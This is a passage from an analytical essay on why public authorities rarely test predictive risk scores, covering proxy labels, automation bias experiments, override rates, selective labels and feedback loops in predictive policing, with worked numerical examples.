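Such doubts seem to have changed little in practice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds that field studies of risk tools rarely discuss distortions in how their data were produced, even though biased data can distort the test of a model as well as the model itself. The problem extends beyond crime. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) notes that records of who uses a public service reflect both who needs it and who can get it, so errors in these records often follow a pattern.

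### When a proxy is good enough

An official could fairly reply that every measurement needs some proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) accepts that measurement bias is inevitable. Even an autopsy is a proxy for the true cause of death. About 18% of the full autopsy reports available to McComish and colleagues listed diagnoses without clearly naming the underlying cause, so a doctor had to work it out. An authority that waited for a perfect record before testing would never test, and would know less than one that tested against arrests and understood their limits.

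Whether a proxy is good enough depends largely on what determines who gets recorded. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* holds that errors are especially harmful when they bias the records against a vulnerable group. If East and West had both missed the same share of frauds, the agency could at least have compared the two offices fairly. But *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites work showing that even patternless errors in training records can make a model systematically biased.

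*Man and machine* recommends putting more trust in outcomes that do not depend on police resources, such as failure to appear in court. The court knows whom it expected and can record every absence, wherever the person lives. Failure to appear is a good proxy when a court wants to know whom to remind about a hearing, but a worse one for predicting who will flee, because it counts someone who missed the bus the same as someone who left the country.

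A proxy with obvious gaps can also be acceptable if local facts support it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts homelessness, using stays in shelters and other homelessness services as the outcome. This misses people who sleep in cars, on the street or on friends' sofas. The developers argue that most homeless people in the county use these services at some point, particularly in winter, and that their twelve-month window always includes a winter. They warn that the same measure would miss many more people in a warmer place. Their defence is persuasive because someone could check it, but it depends on local conditions, so a city in Florida could not simply adopt the model and rely on Allegheny's test results.

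The most direct way to judge a proxy is to investigate a small random sample thoroughly and compare the findings with the routine records, much as Agarwal and colleagues did with hospital charts. If the benefits agency investigated 500 random claims from West, it would find about ten frauds, whereas it would expect two from the office's records. A police force can't investigate a random sample of residents for undetected crimes, so if it has tested a tool only against arrests, it should say that the tool predicts arrests.

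## How ease of use affects checking by officials

Suppose the caseworker in the family services department opens forty files in a day and follows the score in every one. Her manager sees forty agreements in the log but can't tell why she followed the scores. She may have read each score as she reads the address, without considering that it could be wrong. She may have thought about the software and decided that it is usually right. Or she may have doubted several scores but followed them anyway, because departing from a score means filling in a form and explaining herself to the manager.

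A caseworker has lost sight of the system in Bowker and Star's sense only if it never occurs to them to question it. Someone who trusts the software is still aware of it, as is someone who resents it but has no time to argue. Psychologists' usual terms do not separate these cases, because they describe what people do without giving the cause. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself, and complacency is the habit of watching an automated system less closely than it needs. The cause matters to an authority that wants more checking, because telling staff the error rate may help a caseworker who trusts the score too much but does little for one who already doubts it and has eleven minutes for each file.

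Trust can also have little to do with how often a system is right. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who built or managed machine-learning systems for public bodies in five countries. An analytics lead at a tax department said that clients tended to lose faith in a model that left out their favourite risk indicators, even if they had not looked at its results. A modeller at a regional police department said that senior managers were impressed by a system for predicting car accidents, which looked 100% accurate because accidents are so rare, although its precision was only 20%. Both accounts come from the modellers, and the clients and managers might have described events differently.

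### Two experiments with simulated flight

Much of the research on complacency goes back to an experiment reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993). Volunteers at a simplified flight simulator steered a marker towards a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system missed a fault, and the volunteer was supposed to notice and step in.

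Sixteen engine faults occurred in each ten-minute block. For some volunteers, the automation detected the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For others, it switched between these two rates from block to block. Volunteers with steady automation noticed only about a third of the faults it missed, while those with changing automation noticed about four fifths. This difference appeared after about twenty minutes. In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they noticed nearly every missed fault whether or not the automation was steady.

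So once a machine took over a task, people shifted their attention to the tasks that clearly needed it. A caseworker with forty files and a ringing phone is in much the same position, while a colleague who only reviews scores is closer to the volunteers who had only the gauges to watch.

The experiment supports the claim about ease of use less strongly than people often assume, because the automation was equally easy to use in both groups. The groups differed in whether the automation gave the volunteers a reason to keep looking. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected more generally that a missed fault does not prove that anyone neglected the gauges. A person with three tasks who glances at each one as often as is sensible will still miss some faults. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often a sensible person would look and show that the volunteers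 looked less often.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) avoided part of this difficulty in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by including a group without an automated aid. Eighty students flew a simulated mission, some with gauges and a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and the rest with gauges alone. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

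On six occasions the aid did not announce an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Skitka and her colleagues called the students' misses errors of omission. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. The researchers called these errors of commission. An earlier study by members of the same group found similar errors among airline pilots, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

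In the family services department, an error of omission would be overlooking a child in danger because the family's score is low, and an error of commission would be sending someone to visit a family because of a score that the file contradicts. Officials may check even less than the students did, because the students could check unusually easily against a perfectly reliable gauge on the screen, whereas a caseworker has to ring the school, and the school may be wrong. On the other hand, officials may check more because they know their field and answer for their decisions, while a student in a simulator has little to lose.

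### Easy to follow and easy to check

Neither flight experiment varied how convenient the automation was. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) came closer in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people online to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some versions of the program showed the advice and an explanation immediately. Others made people wait for the advice, ask for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. People followed wrong advice less often when they faced one of these obstacles, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

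This finding directly supports the link between convenience and checking, and it suggests a problem for any authority that judges software by staff satisfaction. But swapping ingredients is very different from child protection, and people who put up with a short delay in an experiment might find a way around it after a few months in a job.

People may also check more when checking is convenient. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They followed wrong advice less when the explanation made a route easy to check, and when the researchers paid more for a correct answer. The effect of pay suggests that inattention and misplaced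 trust do not fully explain over-reliance.

"Easy to use" can therefore mean that a score is easy to follow or that it is easy to check, and these have opposite effects on checking. Suppose the council puts the 74 on the first page of the file and moves the records behind it to a separate program. The caseworker can then follow the score immediately but needs ten minutes to check it. If a click on the 74 opened the school and police entries behind it, the score would be just as easy to follow, but the caseworker could spot an out-of-date entry in seconds. Bowker and Star's remark about ease does not distinguish between these two designs.

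Grazia Romeo and Daniela Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* and concluded that too much trust and too little attention explain only part of automation bias. They also point to people's expertise and the effort needed to verify automated advice. Explanations can worsen the bias if they are too technical, or so simple that they reassure people without helping them to check.

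Professionals follow bad advice too. In a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues posted in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others. Some of the gap may come from losing good advice on those three cases rather than from automation bias, because the comparison group had good advice on all six. With a third group that had no advice, the researchers could have measured how much.

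### Accepting and rejecting at the Home Office

An official's effort depends partly on the screen she uses, so a designer can make agreeing easier than disagreeing without telling anyone to agree. The British Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches immigration records and recommends which case an official should consider next and for what action. The official then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

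Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024) describes training materials that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with large backlogs from accepting every recommendation, since examining a case critically and rejecting the recommendation takes so much more work.

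The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate (*Decision notice*, 2024). It said that accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. It also said that it checks a random sample of data from each rule or feature once a year.

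The Commissioner accepted this description of the tool. But he was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, which did not require him to find out how carefully officials read the recommendations. The Home Office also says that IPIC "is not trained", so it is a hand-coded system and perhaps not a predictive one. It is therefore limited evidence about risk scores, although an official using a score from a trained model could have the same two buttons.

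Suppose an official receives 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. Checking each one takes three minutes, and writing an explanation for a rejection takes two. If she checks everything and rejects the 10 wrong ones, she spends 300 minutes on checking and 20 on explanations. If she accepts everything unread, she spends no time on either. Abolishing the explanations would save the careful official only 20 of her 320 minutes, so she has much more time to gain by skipping the checks. The explanation may still deter her more than two minutes' work normally would, because it puts her name to a judgement that a manager can question.

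The Home Office's point about the casework systems matters because an official who accepts a recommendation may also have to enter the action and carry it out. If so, she may clear her list faster by writing a one-line rejection. The buttons alone are therefore not enough to judge whether the design favours acceptance, which also depends on who does the later work.

Asking officials to explain their rejections is also useful, because the reasons can help the people who write the rules see where a rule goes wrong. The Home Office could keep this benefit and reduce the imbalance by asking officials to explain a random one in twenty of their acceptances too. In the example, that would add about ten minutes to the official's work.

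### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

In 2014 Poland introduced a computerised tool that sorted unemployed people by what officials called their "employment potential". The law required local labour offices to assign people a profile immediately after they registered, as the constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, explains in its ruling on the scheme. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could receive.

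A clerk interviewed each unemployed person at a computer and chose from fixed answers. According to an account published by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The software added up a score and assigned the person one of three profiles. Profile I covered 2% of unemployed people, Profile II 65% and Profile III 33%.

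Clerks were free to depart from the software's decisions, but AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign organisation, reported in *Automating Society* (2019) that they questioned fewer than 1 in 100. Their reasons included a lack of time, a belief that the process was objective and a fear of repercussions from their supervisors, which has little to do with the software. None of these reasons suggests that the clerks had stopped noticing the tool, which they had to work through with every newly registered person. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the Polish tool, cites Bowker and Star for the idea that such tools often remain invisible, but this refers to the attention of the public and academics.

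The scheme's rules may also explain the low figure. HIIG reports that they made it difficult to change someone's category. Poland's human rights ombudsman, the Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2016), objected in an application that the law also gave unemployed people no way to contest their profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska likewise conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived people of a right of appeal. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon, which collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people, recommended that Poland introduce one. An appeal would have given clerks a reason to look at a profile again and information they didn't have the first time.

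The figure also omits any disagreement that clerks acted on before the software gave a result. A clerk who expected it to put someone in the wrong profile could have chosen a different one of the 22 obstacles when filling in the form. The log would then record her as agreeing with the software, although she had in effect overruled it. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled against the part of the law that left the profiling method to a ministerial regulation, and the government later abolished the scheme.

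### Officials who do not simply follow

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concludes that the "vast majority" of research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. By oversight he means human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, which is close to what checking means here. His conclusion is about ability as well as willingness, so an official could examine every score carefully and still be unable to tell which ones were wrong.

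Two studies of public decisions give some reason to doubt that officials simply defer to automated predictions. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants read about a school that had to decide which teacher's contract not to renew. They saw a prediction of how well each teacher would perform, along with other evidence that gave them reason to doubt it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

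In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result. Participants in the second experiment were also more likely to follow a negative prediction when it concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority and so matched a common stereotype, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

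The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not defer to the algorithm either, and this time they did not show selective adherence. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm. The publicity may have made civil servants more careful, but the experiment could not test this.

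These results are good evidence against the idea that officials defer to advice just because a computer produced it. They are weaker evidence about convenience, because both kinds of advice were equally easy to follow and participants had one decision to make instead of forty. If selective adherence occurs in real offices, some checking would be worse than none, because an official who questions a high score for a family like her own but accepts the same score for an immigrant family adds her own prejudice to the scores.

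In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied real decisions by child-abuse hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The screeners decide which reports the county should investigate, and since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. For a time, a technical fault gave the software some wrong inputs, so some scores were higher or lower than they should have been. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the original and the corrected scores.

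Screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. When the displayed score was high but the corrected score was low, they were less likely to send the report for investigation than when both were high. This held even for the highest scores, where a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

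The probable reason is that they could compare the score with the caller's account and with records of the family's earlier contact with the county. The Polish clerk mainly had the answers she had just typed in. An official who receives only a list of names has even less information, and in Bristol staff stopped checking such lists.

The Allegheny study is limited evidence that checking works. The faulty scores were not randomly assigned, and a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the model's intended output, which could itself have been mistaken about the child. Screeners also followed many of the faulty scores. And when a screener sensibly sets aside one strange score, she deals with only that report without finding the fault in the software, which will go on producing strange scores for her colleagues.

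### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs from which officials decide to depart. It depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on how carefully officials check it, so a low rate does not by itself prove that officials approve everything without looking, though critics often treat it as proof.

Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 outputs and override 100 of them, a rate of 1%. Office A has an accurate system and careful staff. Office B has a poor system, and its staff override outputs more or less at random.

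| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs that staff override | 90 | 20 |
| Right outputs that staff override | 10 | 80 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs that staff follow | 10 | 1,980 |

A manager who knew only the override rate could not tell these offices apart. In Office A, a higher rate would almost certainly mean worse decisions, because only ten wrong outputs are left to catch.

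Officials may also have good grounds for following a score. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that risk tools are generally more accurate than unstructured human judgement, citing a meta-analysis of 31 studies that compared the two directly. An officer who knows this and seldom departs from a tool may be acting sensibly. But the finding is an average across many tools, so it doesn't show that a particular tool is accurate if nobody has tested it on local cases. Kent and colleagues also warn that tools vary greatly in quality and that many operate where few or no staff could tell when a model has stopped working properly.

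They also describe a case in which close attention did not produce good predictions. Police in the United Kingdom use a form called DASH to structure a conversation with a victim of domestic abuse, and the officer then grades the risk. Officers can hardly overlook the form, because they have to go through it aloud with the victim, yet in one study their predictions based on it were not much better than chance.

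A high override rate is not a reliable sign of good checking either. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) examined American bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode its recommendations, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Judges in both groups might override equally often, but they differ in which recommendations they reject.

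It is therefore more useful to compare, as De-Arteaga and her colleagues did, how often officials override wrong outputs with how often they override right ones. In Office A, staff override 90% of the wrong outputs and about 0.1% of the right ones. In Office B, they override 1% of each, so their checking does not separate right outputs from wrong ones. To make this comparison, an authority has to know which outputs were wrong in at least a sample of cases, and it can't learn that from its own log of overrides. An authority that cites its staff's checking as a reason not to test the system would therefore need a test to find out whether the checking works.

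## Why wrong predictions do not show up as breakdowns

A wrong score doesn't interrupt an authority's work. It arrives as promptly as a right one and in the same format, so the caseworker carries on as usual. Star and Ruhleder describe infrastructure as becoming visible when it breaks, but the service stops in each of their examples: a server that goes down, a bridge that washes out and a power cut. An authority that doesn't test its system therefore can't rely on breakdowns to reveal serious faults in its predictions.

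### A server outage and a wrong score

Suppose the scores in the family services department fail to load one morning. Every caseworker notices within minutes. Because it happened to all of them at once, they can infer that the fault is in the software or the network, not in one family's file. Someone calls the IT desk, and when the scores reappear, everyone can see that the repair worked.

The next day the scores load normally, but one family's 74 should have been a 20, because the software has mixed up two people with the same name. The caseworker visits within five days and finds nothing wrong, but she has learned little about whether the score was right. The software may have made a mistake, the trouble may not have started yet, or the parents may have hidden it. Even if the scores are accurate, 26 of every 100 families with a 74 will have no child in care two years later, and this family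 could be one of them. One family's outcome can't contradict the prediction unless the score was 0 or 100. To test the scores, somebody would have to count how many of all the families with scores in the seventies had a child in care two years later.

If the software makes the opposite mistake and scores a family 20 instead of 74, nobody visits, and nothing happens that week to reveal the error. A child from that family may enter care eighteen months later, but the social worker who arranges it has no particular reason to look up the old score.

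| | Scores fail to load | One score is too high | One score is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could notice | Every caseworker | The visiting caseworker and the family | Whoever later deals with the harm |
| When | Within minutes | Days later | Months or years later, if ever |
| What they can infer | The system has failed | This score may have been wrong | Very little, unless they look up the old score |

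### A thousand errors found and a thousand missed

An authority misjudges its own system mainly because of the cases the system misses. Suppose a benefits agency handles 100,000 claims in a year, of which 2,000 are wrong. Its software flags 5,000 claims. Staff investigate them all and find that 1,000 are wrong.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
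| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%, and recall is 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%. But the agency can fill in only the top row, because it never sees the 1,000 errors that the software missed. It can truthfully announce that the software found 1,000 errors, and the top row would be the same if the software had missed 100 (a recall of 91%) or 10,000 (a recall of 9%).

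The agency could estimate the number of missed errors by investigating a random sample of 2,000 of the 95,000 unflagged claims. About 1.05% of the unflagged claims are wrong (1,000 ÷ 95,000), so the sample would contain about 21 errors. Multiplying 21 by 47.5 (95,000 ÷ 2,000) gives roughly 1,000 missed errors.

A different random sample might have contained 15 errors or 28. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, here

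√(2,000 × 0.0105 × 0.9895 × (1 − 2,000/95,000)) ≈ 4.5 errors.

The last factor makes a small correction for drawing the sample from a limited pile of claims. The conventional 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is about 8.85 errors in the sample, or 8.85 × 47.5 ≈ 420 in the whole pile. So the agency could say that the software missed between 580 and 1,420 errors and that its recall is between 41% and 63%.

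That range is wide, and halving it would take nearly four times as many claims, but it is narrow enough to be useful. If the supplier had promised a recall of 90%, the sample should have contained two or three errors, but it contained 21.

### When only some cases have a known outcome

Computer scientists call this the problem of selective labels. A label is the recorded outcome used to train or test a model, and the labels are selective because an earlier decision determined which cases would have one. The name comes from a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, but medical researchers knew of a closely related problem much earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work from 1983 on "verification bias", which arises when doctors confirm who has a disease only among the patients they chose to send for a definitive test.

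The decision that reveals the outcome determines which mistakes stay hidden. The benefits agency learns the truth only about the claims it investigates, so it can't see the errors in the rest. By contrast, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that a court finds out whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if a judge released that defendant, so the court can't see whom it jailed needlessly.

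D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants whom its loan officers had approved. If the software would have refused someone the officers approved, he could check whether that borrower had defaulted. If it would have approved someone the officers refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. He points out that the visible mistakes, the bad loans, mostly cost the lender money, while the invisible ones mostly hurt applicants who would have repaid.

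The outcomes of approved applicants may be a poor guide to how similar refused applicants would have behaved. An officer may have refused someone for a reason that never entered the data, such as how the applicant answered a question. There may also be no similar approved applicants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that if human decision-makers find some kind of case very easy to rule out, no case of that kind will ever have a recorded outcome.

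In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out how much an authority can still learn. In the trial they propose, officials make every final decision but see the software's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. A made-up version of the loan example shows what such a trial can and can't measure. Two groups of 1,000 applicants differ only by chance. Officers who work without recommendations approve 500 people in the first group, of whom 465 repay and 35 default. Officers who see recommendations approve 600 in the second group, of whom 520 repay and 80 default.

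Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But the two groups started with about the same number of applicants who would have repaid, so the officers with recommendations must have turned away about 55 fewer of them. These officers also lent to 45 more people who defaulted. The lender can therefore compare the officers' mistakes with and without the software.

The software on its own is harder to judge. Suppose it would have approved 550 people in each group. The table shows what happened to these people.

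| | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Refused, so unknown | Possible defaults among the 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 420 | 30 | 100 | 30 to 130 |
| Officers with recommendations | 400 | 60 | 90 | 60 to 150 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested relying on the most lenient decision-makers, because they leave the fewest outcomes unknown. Here that gives a range of 60 to 150 defaults. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that taking the best evidence from each group can narrow the range. The second group shows that at least 60 of the 550 would default, and the first shows that at least 420 would repay, so the number of defaults lies between 60 and 130. Nobody can narrow this range further without more assumptions about how the officers decide. As D'Amour explains, the lender cannot work out which applicants both sets of officers would have approved, because the officers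 had reasons they did not record.

The newest work has not removed this limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still gets only a partial answer when a judge may have seen something missing from the data. To get an exact answer, it assumes that among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of which outcomes to observe does not depend on the outcomes, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. These are strong assumptions about a judge, but a random sample of unflagged claims meets both by design, provided the staff investigate every claim in it.

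In a simulation, researchers know every outcome because they invent the cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated the position of a child-abuse hotline, which learns what happened to a child only if a screener sends the report for investigation. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse when the screened-out cases had no recorded outcomes. The researchers could measure the drop because they had kept the true outcomes for testing, which a real hotline does not have for the cases it screens out.

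### When the prediction changes the record

Even a recorded outcome can mislead, because officials may have changed it by acting on the prediction. Suppose the council visits a family with a score of 74 and arranges help, and the child stays at home. A correct warning now looks like a false alarm. In another family, the visit uncovers the sort of neglect that nobody would have noticed in a family with a low score, and the child enters care. That family's score looks right partly because it led to the visit.

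Police patrols are the best-studied example of a prediction that produces its own supporting evidence. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this with an urn of coloured balls. One police officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. Red balls stand for crime recorded in A and black balls for crime recorded in B. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds another ball of the same colour. They make the generous assumption that the officer's chance of finding a crime matches the true crime rate. They also assume that nobody else reports any crime.

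If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the officer should spend equal time in each. Ensign and colleagues show that the split instead settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start and the luck of the draws. The officer might spend 80% of her days in one neighbourhood, and about 80% of the recorded crime would then come from there. Anyone who tested the predictions against the crime records would conclude that they were about right.

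If the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. With 50 balls of each colour, the chance that the next ball added is black is 11/21, or about 52%. Each black ball makes another visit to B more likely, and so another black ball. In the long run the officer goes only to B, although dividing the visits in proportion to crime would give A almost half of them.

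Ensign and colleagues used figures from Oakland, California, where an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac had estimated drug use in each area from public health data. The district with the most recorded incidents had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day and the next had 2.82, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols shared between them. In the simulation, it ended up with all of them. When the researchers gave equal weight to crimes that residents reported, the error shrank, but their formula still gives the first district about 60%.

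An error estimate of three percentage points, which may seem too small to worry about, rests on the assumption that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that differences in reporting habits can affect predictions even if the police use only residents' reports.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a remedy, discarding some records of the crimes that officers discover on patrol. If officers go to A nine days in ten, the force drops nine tenths of the crimes they discover there and one tenth of those in B. Suppose the areas are equally criminal and officers discover nine crimes in A for every one in B. After the cut, each area contributes 0.9. The researchers tried this on a version of PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. Its predictions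 had varied wildly between simulated runs. With the remedy they still fluctuated a lot, but around the correct share. The remedy depends on knowing which crimes officers discovered and which ones residents reported. The researchers say it may also fail if the records don't follow true crime rates in the first place.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared predictive policing in Baltimore with the ordinary alternative, hotspot policing, in which police concentrate on places with a lot of recorded crime. Feedback again concentrated the patrols. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hotspot policing, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios. According to the study, the ranking could change with the length of the simulation. A city that ran a six-month trial might therefore choose the system that would perform worse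 after five years.

*FairSense* (2025), a study of how fairness changes as systems stay in use, points out that a short-lived rise in crime or a single inaccurate prediction can start such a loop. Either one can send extra police to an area, where they then discover more crime.

### People who see one case each

The benefits agency's software also wrongly flagged 4,000 people. They know their claims were correct, so they can notice a mistake more easily than anyone in the office. But each knows about only one letter and one request for payslips, and these would look the same whether the software were wrong four times out of five or once in a hundred. Many won't know that software chose them.

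If 50 flagged claimants come to a welfare adviser and 40 turn out to have done nothing wrong, she has good reason to suspect the software. She still couldn't calculate how often its flags are correct, because flagged people who did nothing wrong may be more likely to ask for help. She will also hear almost nothing about the errors the software missed, because claimants whom the agency overpays have little reason to complain and those it underpays may not realise it.

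Automation can also remove people's chances to point out a mistake. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that a person can tell a loan officer that her credit file is wrong, but may have no such chance when the application is automated. It also cites the British postmasters, hundreds of whom were convicted of theft or fraud over about twenty years because of flawed software. That software made no predictions, but the case shows how long people can mistake a fault in a shared system for a series of separate problems. A court that looked at one postmaster's accounts could take the missing money for theft, but comparing hundreds of similar shortfalls would have pointed to the software.

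### What a breakdown teaches

Many writers on infrastructure think people can learn a lot from breakdowns. Places Journal's *Maintenance and Care* quotes the repair scholar Steven Jackson on the "world-disclosing properties" of breakdown. If that is right, an authority might at least learn about its system when the server fails.

Young (2021), in *Now You See It (Now You Don't)*, argues that people expect too much of breakdowns. He distinguishes the view that a technology works because somebody designed and built it properly from the view that it works because people constantly maintain and repair it. He argues that experiencing a breakdown does little to move anyone from the first view to the second, and he would rather researchers studied everyday maintenance than waited for things to fail.

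Users and maintainers see a system differently, which helps to explain why wrong predictions do not show up as breakdowns. Discard Studies' *Beyond breakdown* (2017) describes the workers who maintain the signs in the Paris metro. Every day they check for mould, rust, fading and missing signs so that they can fix these problems before passengers notice. The workers see the signs as fragile, while passengers see them as reliable. A passenger who does notice a missing sign learns only about that one, and could easily conclude that the rest need no maintenance.

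When a caseworker's scores fail to load, she learns that they come from a server and that the Monday meeting depends on them, but she doesn't learn about any of the flaws that the data scientist who maintains the scoring system already knows about. When the scores return at eleven, she has every reason to think the problem is over.

Young's argument about users is convincing, but maintainers don't see everything. The data scientist knows that last night's calculation finished and that no field was empty. She can't learn from this how many children with low scores later came to harm, and she could keep the software running faultlessly for years without finding out. Jackson also thinks that fixers see things that designers and users don't, so he and Young may agree more than it first appears.

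Breakdowns can be informative if someone has kept the right records, as with the faulty scores in Allegheny County, which researchers could recalculate later.

### Wrong predictions that people do notice

Some predictions are easy to check. If an ambulance service expects 300 calls on Saturday and gets 500, everyone in the control room knows by the evening that the forecast was wrong. The outcome is known quickly, the service counts every call, and the forecast has little effect on how many people fall ill. None of these conditions holds for a score that estimates a child's chance of entering care within two years.

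People also notice a sudden change in their workload. If the benefits software flagged 5,000 claims one year and 15,000 the next, somebody would ask why. If it kept flagging 5,000 but gradually got worse at choosing them, the workload would stay the same, and the number of errors found would fall slowly enough for a manager to think claimants had become more honest.

The worst failures may lead to an inquiry. If a child dies, investigators may look up the family's old score and find that the software rated the risk as low, at 12. But even if that score was accurate, 12 in 100 such families would have a child enter care. Investigators can't tell from one death whether the software misses few such children or most of them, though the death may persuade the council to find out.

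Officials notice a wrong prediction if it contradicts something they already know. Police in Bristol built models to identify children at risk of exploitation, using records from the council and other public bodies. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* that the police later stopped using the council's data, and the models kept producing scores without it. Council staff grew suspicious because girls they knew to be exploited did not appear on the lists, and because recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. Staff could make these checks only for children they already knew about, so nothing would prompt them to look for an unknown child who was missing from the lists.

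## Why authorities do not test what they rely on

Wrong predictions seldom interrupt anyone's work, so an authority learns how often its system is right only if someone asks for a test and someone else agrees to spend staff time on it. That may never happen, even in an office where everyone knows about the system and several people doubt it.

### Who would have to ask

The family services department could test its score at five points between buying the software and using it every day, but a different person would have to ask for the test at each point.

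| Stage | What the council could test | Who would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The supplier's model on the council's own old files | The purchasing officer who writes the contract |
| Pilot | Scores that caseworkers can't see, against what later happens to the families | The project manager |
| Launch | Recall at the proposed threshold of 70 | The director who approves the launch |
| Change of data | New scores against old ones for the same families | The data scientist |
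| Yearly review | Scores from two years ago against care records | The service manager who renews the contract |

The purchase is probably the best of these chances to test. The supplier still wants the sale, and the old files already show which children entered care, so the authority doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But the purchasing officer knows more about contracts than about recall, and will probably require a test only if someone in family services suggests it.

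The pilot lasts six months, which is too short to check predictions about the next two years. In that time the project manager can find out whether the scores load, whether caseworkers open them and whether they like the software. A convenient system does well on all three. The director may then approve the launch because of a favourable report that contains nothing about accuracy. In that case convenience has helped to bring an untested system into use, even though people are still aware of the system.

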